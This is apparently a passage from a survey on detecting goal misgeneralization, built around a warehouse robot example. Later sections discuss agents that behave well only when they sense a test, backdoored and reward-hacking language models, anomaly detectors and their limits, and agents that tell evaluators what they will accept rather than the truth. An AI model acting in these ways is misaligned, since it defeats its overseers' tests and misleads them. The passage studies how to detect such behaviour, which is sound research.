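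The assumption about scores is harder to meet, because a reward that was accurate in training may be wrong in the unusual situations that matter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this seems unavoidable. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers also want it to say whether the sun was shining, but they can't observe that directly, so they can't score its answer against the truth.

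The developers want a system that reports what it believes. A capable system could instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. If the evaluators are always right in training, a system with either goal gets a perfect score. The goals differ when the evaluators would be mistaken, and a score based on their verdicts then favours the wrong goal. A search for regret on that score would find none for the system that gives acceptable answers, and might find some for the honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

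### Collecting different behaviours

Some searches don't need a score for the intended goal. Novelty search, for example, rewards a run for being unlike earlier ones. The tester summarizes each run in a few numbers, such as where it ended and how long it took. The search then measures the average distance between a new run's numbers and those of the most similar earlier runs, and keeps changing the environment to find runs for which this distance is larger.

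Whether this reveals a moved coin depends on the summary. If the summary contains only the character's final position, all runs in which the CoinRun agent reaches the right-hand wall look the same, wherever the coin was. Only runs in which it dies or gets stuck in an unusual place stand out. If the summary also includes the character's distance from the coin, runs in which the agent misses the coin stand out too.

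Quality-diversity search looks for a varied set of solutions that also score well on a measure of quality. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites, which stores solutions in a grid. Each axis is a feature the user chooses, and each cell holds the best solution found so far for that combination of features. The search for weaknesses in TiZero worked this way, with regret as the measure of quality. A tester without a trustworthy score could drop the quality measure and keep one run for each cell.

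Suppose the warehouse has ten shelves. One axis of the grid is the shelf named on the label, and the other is the shelf where the parcel ends up. A robot that reads labels can fill only the ten cells on the diagonal. A robot that goes to the blue shelf can fill all 100 as the search repaints the shelves. A person looking at the grid would notice the difference immediately, without scoring anything. But this depends on the tester choosing the label as an axis. If the axes were the length of the trip and the robot's top speed, the two robots might fill the same cells.

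Testers therefore still put some knowledge of the goal into the search. According to *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026), expert users set the features in MAP-Elites. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) shows how much a well-chosen feature can help. In its tests of robots that infer what a person wants and help them do it, one feature was the highest probability the robot gave to any goal other than the person's real one. This led the search to collect failures in which the robot had misunderstood the person as well as failures in which it had understood correctly. To calculate that feature, testers must know the person's real goal and be able to read the robot's estimates.

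Choosing features too narrowly can hide problems. Lipkis and Agogino warn that steering a search towards the failures testers expect may prevent it from finding unknown ones, which may be the most serious. Using more features reduces this risk but makes the grid grow quickly. Four features with ten values each give 10,000 cells, and eight give 100 million.

A tester can try every situation if the world is small enough. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that were absent from training. This required neither a score nor a guess at what each agent had learned. The tests showed that agents trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of the earlier object, even when those features played no part in the later training. A tester who varied only the features that mattered in the latest stage of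 training might have missed this preference. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and 1,000 objects would give almost half a million.

### How much remains unseen

A search of this kind has no obvious stopping point, because the next run might always show something new. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many animals belong to species they have not yet recorded, puts a number on that chance. The tester sorts $n$ runs into classes, counts the classes that appeared exactly once, $f_1$, and estimates the probability that the next run belongs to an unseen class as

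$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If exactly two classes appeared only once in 1,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run belongs to a new class is 0.002. A run picked at random from the 1,000 has a 2 in 1,000 chance of belonging to a class missing from the other 999, because only those two runs have a class that no other run shares. One further run should have about the same chance of belonging to a new class.

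*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to software testing, where a fuzzer feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs. If none of them has exposed an error, any error would belong to a new class, so the chance of a new class is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate in the same way. Böhme restricts the guarantee to detectable vulnerabilities, those the tester's analysis can identify when they occur.

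For the warehouse, that restriction excludes the fault that matters. Suppose the tester sorts 1,000 runs by what the robot hit and finds two collisions, one with a pillar and one with another robot. Each kind has appeared once, so the estimated chance of a new kind of collision in the next run is 0.002. In about 50 of these runs, the robot would deliver to the wrong shelf, but those runs all fall in the large class without a collision and do not affect the estimate. Neither would any other unacceptable run that the predicate does not mark.

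The tester can include deliveries to the wrong shelf by classifying whole behaviours instead of marked failures. If the classes record whether the parcel reached the addressed shelf, another shelf or the floor, these deliveries form their own class, and a person who looks at one run from each class will find them. The estimate then also covers unseen kinds of delivery. The tester doesn't have to judge which classes are acceptable, but still has to decide which differences between runs count.

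That decision can move the estimate almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If the tester treats every distinct path through the warehouse as a class, all 1,000 runs may be unique, and the estimate is 1. If the tester uses broad classes and the runs fall into only three, each seen many times, the estimate is 0, even though a rare fourth class may not have appeared yet.

The runs should also be random draws from the conditions of use. A search that favours high regret or novelty changes what it samples as it learns, so the estimate would describe what the search is likely to find next rather than what the robot is likely to do at work. Böhme tested the estimate with a fuzzer that adapts in this way, running it on six programs for more than eight months in total. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. That is encouraging for software testing, but the estimate still does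 not cover conditions that the test leaves out.

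## Can behaviour identify the goal, and what do the agent's internals add?

Suppose a search does reach a warehouse with swapped shelves, and the robot leaves the parcel on the blue one. A tester can mark the run as failed by comparing the label with the shelf, without knowing why the robot failed. The robot may pursue blue shelves, go to whichever shelf is nearest, or have misread the label. These explanations predict different behaviour. Repainting the shelves would redirect a robot that pursues blue shelves but not one that goes to the nearest shelf, and a sharper camera would help only a robot that misreads labels.

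The tester needs some knowledge of the intended goal to detect the bad outcome. Identifying the goal behind that outcome requires a list of candidate goals and an assumption about how an agent turns a goal into behaviour. What the tester can establish from behaviour depends largely on that assumption.

### Choosing the environments

The most favourable case is an agent that always acts optimally for some unknown reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why an observer may fail to identify that function. The first is that two reward functions may differ only by an added constant or a positive scaling factor. This is harmless because such differences never change which actions are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second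 is that the agent may never face a choice that shows which of two goals it has, which an experimenter can fix by changing the environment.

Two warehouses are enough for a simple example. In one, the addressed shelf is blue and the robot delivers there, which fits a reward for correct addresses as well as a reward for blue shelves. In the other, the addressed shelf is green, a blue shelf stands equally close, and the robot goes to the blue one. A perfectly rational robot that valued the correct address more would have gone to the green shelf, so the experimenter can discard every reward function that ranks the address above the colour. Let $K(E,\pi)$ be the set of reward functions for which policy $\pi$ is optimal in environment $E$. After $n$ experiments, the remaining candidates are

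$$K=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}K(E_i,\pi_i)$$

A reward that is the same in every state makes all behaviour equally good, so no experiment can rule it out. Amin and Singh exclude this case and ask only whether an experimenter can identify the rewards of an agent that prefers some states to others.

With complete control over the environment, the answer is yes. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, either staying in one or moving to the other. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the most valuable state. A similar contest finds the least valuable state. For every other state $s$, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, at which point

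$$R(s)=\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}$$

Suppose again that a correct delivery is worth 1, an undelivered parcel 0 and a wrong delivery −2. A robot with these values would be indifferent between keeping the parcel and taking a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the right shelf and a one-third chance of the wrong one. With 1,000 states, it takes about ten experiments to find the best state, ten more to find the worst, and seven more to estimate the values of all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

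Nobody can rearrange a real warehouse this freely, and Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and method they tried had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this strategy comes close to the best possible plan, though it needs somewhat more experiments.

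Unlike a search for regret, this approach doesn't use a score for the intended goal, but someone still has to write the fixed list of states to which it assigns rewards. If the states include the colour of the shelf that holds the parcel but not the address on the label, no reward function over them can represent the intended goal. The approach also assumes that the agent has the same goal in every environment. In its strongest form, it further assumes that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state.

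### Probabilities for candidate goals

An agent that occasionally blunders would defeat this method, because a single wrong turn could eliminate its true goal. Probabilities are more forgiving. The definition of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues already includes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under each possible goal $R$, and Bayes' rule turns it into a probability for each goal once someone has watched the trajectory:

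$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Suppose the delivery robot's goal is either the addressed shelf or the blue shelf, each with a prior probability of one half. Reaching the preferred shelf is worth 3, reaching the other is worth 0, and the probability of each delivery is proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. When the shelves are swapped, a robot that pursues blue goes to the blue shelf about 95 per cent of the time, and one that pursues the address does so about 5 per cent of the time. One delivery to the blue shelf therefore raises the probability of the blue goal from 50 to 95 per cent, and a second raises it to 99.8 per cent. If the shelves are not swapped, both goals predict the same deliveries, so the probability stays at 50 per cent however many runs we observe.

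Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a small grid where they could calculate the probabilities exactly. The candidate goals were all the squares an agent could reach. They compared four kinds of trajectory:

| Trajectory | Probability that an agent with a goal produced it |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 0.9999 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
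| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 0.0674 |

The calculation distinguishes an agent that has lost its skill from one that has kept it. It gives the misgeneralizing agent the same value as the robust one because both clearly pursue some goal. Distinguishing those two requires scoring them on the intended goal.

The possible goals in a grid are easy to list, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their CoinRun test with the permeable wall compared only two hypotheses, moving right and moving to the wall. A goal that is missing from the list receives no probability, however well it fits the behaviour. If the blue shelf were also the nearest one and nobody had listed "go to the nearest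 shelf", the calculation would assign almost all the probability to the wrong goal.

### When the agent may not be rational

Both approaches rely on a known link between goals and behaviour. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always does what is best for its goal, and under the exponential formula it usually does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that this link is known. They call the link a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. An observer who doesn't know the planner has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

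At least three pairs fit the delivery robot equally well:

| Goal | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| Put parcels on blue shelves | Take the actions that best achieve the goal |
| Put parcels on the shelves named on their labels | Treat blue as the mark of the right address |
| Keep parcels off blue shelves | Take the actions that achieve the goal least |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. More experiments don't help, since the result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state.

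A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Some of the shortest programs are useless. One rewards the agent for doing whatever $\pi$ does and adds a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each step, so it is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite goal. If $-p$ denotes the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

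$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A program that describes the reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs.

Writing about how to infer human preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a person is much more complicated than these degenerate ones, because human biases are numerous and irregular. A warehouse robot's behaviour might well have a short and sensible explanation. But the minus signs add just as little complexity for a robot, so simplicity still wouldn't distinguish a robot that competently seeks blue from one that incompetently avoids it.

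According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people in practice use normative assumptions, which are shared beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An engineer who has watched the robot steer around obstacles all day will assume that it isn't trying to avoid the shelf it keeps reaching. Shah and colleagues require that a misgeneralizing agent be capable of the intended task, which plays a similar role because it rules out the explanation that the robot couldn't read labels. This convention is reasonable, but the robot's deliveries alone don't establish it.

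The robot puts the parcel on the same shelf under all three pairs in the table, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether the delivery was wrong. The choice matters when an engineer has to predict what the robot will do in an untested warehouse or decide what to repair.

### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

The robot that reads labels only when it detects a simulator creates a different difficulty. It may be perfectly rational, and the tester may know how it makes decisions, but its deliveries in the simulator don't reveal what it does elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a theorem, for which he needs four definitions:

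- An interaction history $h$ is a finite sequence of observations and actions.
- An evaluation regime $E$ is a test procedure, and $\mathcal H_E$ is the finite set of histories that can occur in it.
- A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how the agent would behave in every possible history, including those outside the test.
- A signal $z$ is anything the agent can observe that carries information about whether it is in the test. An agent is evaluation-aware if its action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$ depend on $z$.

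The theorem takes two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that lead to the same action probabilities in every history in $\mathcal H_E$ but to different ones elsewhere. It concludes that no test of behaviour under $E$ can tell them apart. The proof writes out the probability of seeing a particular history in the test:

$$P_\theta(h)=\mathbb E_z\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{t}q_i\,r_i^{\theta}(z)\Big]$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the test procedure produces the $i$-th observation, $r_i^{\theta}(z)$ is the probability that the agent then takes the $i$-th action, and $\mathbb E_z$ averages over the signals that can occur in the test. Only $r_i^{\theta}(z)$ depends on the hypothesis, and by assumption it has the same value for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ throughout the test. Every possible test record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so a tester can't do better than guess between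 them.

The proof is short because Santos-Grueiro assumes that the set of hypotheses is rich enough to contain such a pair. If a tester could rule out everything except "follow the address" and "follow blue", a single test with swapped shelves would distinguish them and the theorem would not apply. He considers the assumption realistic for large language models, since a finite number of observations typically leaves many hypotheses open, but he doesn't show which of them training is likely to produce. He describes the result as conditional, and it comes from a single-author preprint. He also fine-tuned a small language model to show that ordinary training can produce behaviour that depends on signs of evaluation.

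His example of a grid with lava illustrates the gap. In 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always line the bridge across the lava, but in later use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. A second relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes the safe route when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three can cross safely in every test. Removing some guardrails from the test layouts would expose the agents that depend on them, but not an agent that used some other clue.

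Within the tested range, a failure predicate or a judge can still identify failures, because a delivery to the wrong shelf is wrong whichever hypothesis about the agent's goal explains it.

#### How much the behaviour can change

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that a tester can use. Suppose a decision is equally likely to come from a test or from ordinary use, and let $C$ stand for which of the two it is. Let $Z$ be everything the agent observes before it acts, and $V$ the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any action or set of actions. Then

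$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;C)}$$

where $I(Z;C)$, the mutual information, measures how much the observations reveal about the context. It is zero if tests and use look identical to the agent, in which case the agent must behave the same way in both.

For example, suppose the agent has only one clue, and guessing the context from it would be right 55 per cent of the time in either context. The mutual information is then about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), and $V$ is at most 0.10. If the robot never turned towards the wrong shelf in tests, it could do so in at most 10 per cent of comparable decisions in use. If the guesses were right 90 per cent of the time, the limit would be 86 per cent, which is too high to be much use.

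This gives the tester a reason to make simulations hard to distinguish from real work, for example by replaying recorded shifts. The limit depends on everything the robot observes, so a long run may provide many more clues than a single picture. A tester could train a classifier to tell simulated recordings from real ones and use its success rate to estimate the robot's, but the robot might use a clue that the classifier missed. The swapped shelves are such a clue, because a robot that meets them only in use can use them to tell that it is not in a test.

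### Familiar outputs for unfamiliar reasons

If two hypotheses about the agent's goal predict the same test record, a tester needs other evidence to tell them apart. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the tester looks for that evidence inside the agent's network. The tester collects trusted examples on which the agent worked as intended, then flags a new output if the network seems to have produced it in a different way, even if the output looks normal. In principle, the tester can detect this difference without understanding either process.

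Some of the clearest tests use "quirky" language models, which are trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an anomaly detector that learned only from Alice's easy questions and then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The easy questions stand for cases where people can check the answers, which may be the only cases a real tester has.

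Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the exercise with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and many kinds of detector. They suspected that earlier detectors had partly picked up the names themselves, so they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. In a comparison on Mistral, this made detection as hard or harder on every dataset but one.

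Bob's rule of thumb often gives the same answer as Alice's reasoning, and on those questions checking the answers can't distinguish the two. One detector that used the network's internal activity still did well on them. The probability that it gave a Bob question a higher anomaly score than an Alice question was 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This detector also had access to unlabelled examples from the test set. A tester who has to catch an anomaly the first time it appears would not have such examples, and detectors without them did somewhat worse.

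These averages combine very different results from different tasks. Outside arithmetic, average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

#### Nudging the weights

Many detectors measure how unusual the network's internal activity is. An adversary can defeat them by making harmful processing resemble normal activity. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid this weakness by repeatedly making small changes to the network's weights and observing the effect on its outputs.

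After each change they record the loss on every trusted example, which rises as the network becomes less inclined to give the listed output. They do the same for the new input, using whatever output the original network gave, so they don't need to know the right answer. If the new output and a trusted one depend on the same parts of the network, the two losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four changes move a trusted loss by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If they move the new input's loss by +4, −2, +2 and −4, the correlation is 1, but if they move it by −1, −2, +2 and +1, the correlation is 0. The new input counts as an anomaly if its average correlation with the trusted examples is low.

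Keenan and colleagues also explain why hidden behaviour might stand out. A mechanism that must not disturb normal performance has to be stored mostly in weights that can change without affecting normal outputs. Changing those weights then affects the loss on the anomalous input but hardly affects the losses on trusted inputs.

Most tests of the method used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For instance, a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a picture might make a classifier answer "airplane". On image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it had at least a 0.98 probability of ranking a triggered input above a normal one for several types of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their internal activity.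 These results are much stronger than those for the quirky models, but the two sets of tests used different models and anomalies.

Keenan and colleagues chose backdoors because nobody can reliably produce models that reason deceptively of their own accord, and they only hope that success on backdoors carries over to such models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the more basic difficulty that common tools for decomposing a network identify which internal features are active, but not which mechanisms are. This kind of detector is supposed to compare mechanisms. Changing the weights is one way around this problem, because it doesn't require a list of mechanisms.

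#### The two delivery robots

Mechanistic anomaly detection may miss the ordinary delivery robot's error, because the error has the same cause as the robot's correct deliveries. The robot followed blue in every trusted run, when the addressed shelf was always blue, and it still follows blue after a swap. Even a detector that worked perfectly might report nothing unusual, or respond only to the unfamiliar scene.

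The method works much better for the robot that reads labels only under test. If the trusted runs come from the simulator, the robot's network processed the label in all of them. In the real warehouse it would deliver by colour, and the detector could flag the change even when the delivery was correct because the addressed shelf happened to be blue. But real cameras and lighting would also change how the network processes its input, so the detector might raise many false alarms. The experiments with quirky and backdoored models don't measure how often that would happen.

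### Naming what the network represents

An alarm about an unfamiliar mechanism doesn't identify a goal. A more ambitious approach names parts of the network's activity. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) do this for vision-language-action models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They keep a feature's name only if the name is still accurate on runs that weren't used to choose it. One feature might be active when the gripper is near the bowl, and another when the robot is about to close the gripper.

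Such names could help with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A gripper that closes short of the bowl looks the same from outside whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the monitor reports an early decision to close. For the delivery robot, an engineer would look for features that represent the written address and the shelf's colour, and check which of them affects its steering.

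Accurate names are not enough for that check, so Ahmed and colleagues also forced individual features to high values while the robot moved. In a model called OpenVLA, this pushed the arm in the direction of the feature's name for 12 of 14 motion features. In another model, $\pi_{0.5}$, forcing up a feature that was active before movements in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, the opposite of what an engineer would have predicted from seeing only when the feature was active.

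#### An alarm that learns from failures

Ahmed and colleagues built the monitor's alarm by fitting a simple statistical model to successful and failed runs. They count a run as failed if the robot never reaches the last stage of its task, such as having the bowl on the plate. The labels therefore depend on the intended goal, even though the alarm's only inputs are internal features. If an engineer had labelled all deliveries to blue shelves as successes, the alarm would have been fitted to the robot's goal instead of the intended one.

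With good labels, the alarm worked well in several simulated tasks. On four tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, it caught 99 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. A comparison monitor that used all the activity, without named features, caught 95 per cent of failures and gave twice as many false alarms, so using named features did not reduce accuracy on these tasks.

Results on a physical robot were much weaker, and the main monitors were not clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which were short because an operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong. The best of the variants they had specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a stove and raised one false alarm.

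Explaining a failure also proved harder than detecting one. A language model diagnosed failures from the named features, and for OpenVLA it identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which didn't cover every stage at which a task could fail. They had fixed the list before examining the network, so a feature for an unlisted concept couldn't receive a suitable name. For the warehouse robot, the list would have to include both the address and the colour. If the robot resembles the CoinRun agents, which apparently have no feature for the coin, it may have no feature for the address.

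### Searching for a planted objective

Investigators can combine evidence from a model's internals with what else they know about it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

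The successful teams used behavioural experiments and searches of the training data as well as interpretability tools. Since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't isolate what the internals contributed. The training data could be especially revealing for the delivery robot, because anyone who looked through its training runs with this question in mind might notice that the addressed shelf was always blue, and then know which situation to test.

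### Training the agent to report what it knows

A capable agent may have information showing whether a delivery was wrong. A tester who can't see the addressed shelf could ask the robot whether the parcel is there, and train it to answer honestly. But correct feedback in training doesn't guarantee honest answers, as Friedl and colleagues showed with their example of weather reports.

They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes, and they call an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe an evaluation simulator. Suppose people check the robot's answers against photographs, which always showed the shelf clearly in training. If glare on a sign later makes people mistake the wrong shelf for the right one, the honest robot reports that it delivered to the wrong shelf, while the evaluation simulator reports that it delivered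 to the right one.

The impossibility theorem applies to training that is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally on the training objective. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such training may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general result about goal misgeneralization. When two goals have the same optimal behaviour throughout training but very different optimal behaviour elsewhere, such training may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

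Both results show only what may happen, and neither gives a probability. A separate theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If those mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every optimal agent will be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would sometimes lose reward. This conclusion is stronger, but it requires optimal performance, which real training doesn't reach.

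Friedl and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so a question about the addressed shelf means the same thing to both. They assume that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and they consider only questions about the values of variables, such as where the parcel is. A question about the robot's own goal would need a further account of what it means for a robot to have a goal and to know it.

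The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between honest agents and other capable ones, so it leaves open whether internal evidence could help training favour the honest ones. For this reason, Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability tools. Such training would still need a way to recognize honesty inside a network. Suppose an engineer trains a probe to predict whether a delivery was correct, using the verdicts from the photographs as labels. The probe is a small classifier that reads the robot's internal activity. If the verdicts are always right, the probe might learn to read either what the robot believes about the shelf or what it expects people to conclude, because the two agree in every example.

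The engineer could tell them apart by staging deliveries in which the photograph is misleading and a hidden camera records the truth. If the probe's output matches the hidden camera's record in those cases, the probe is reading something closer to the robot's belief, at least for the kinds of mistake the engineer staged.
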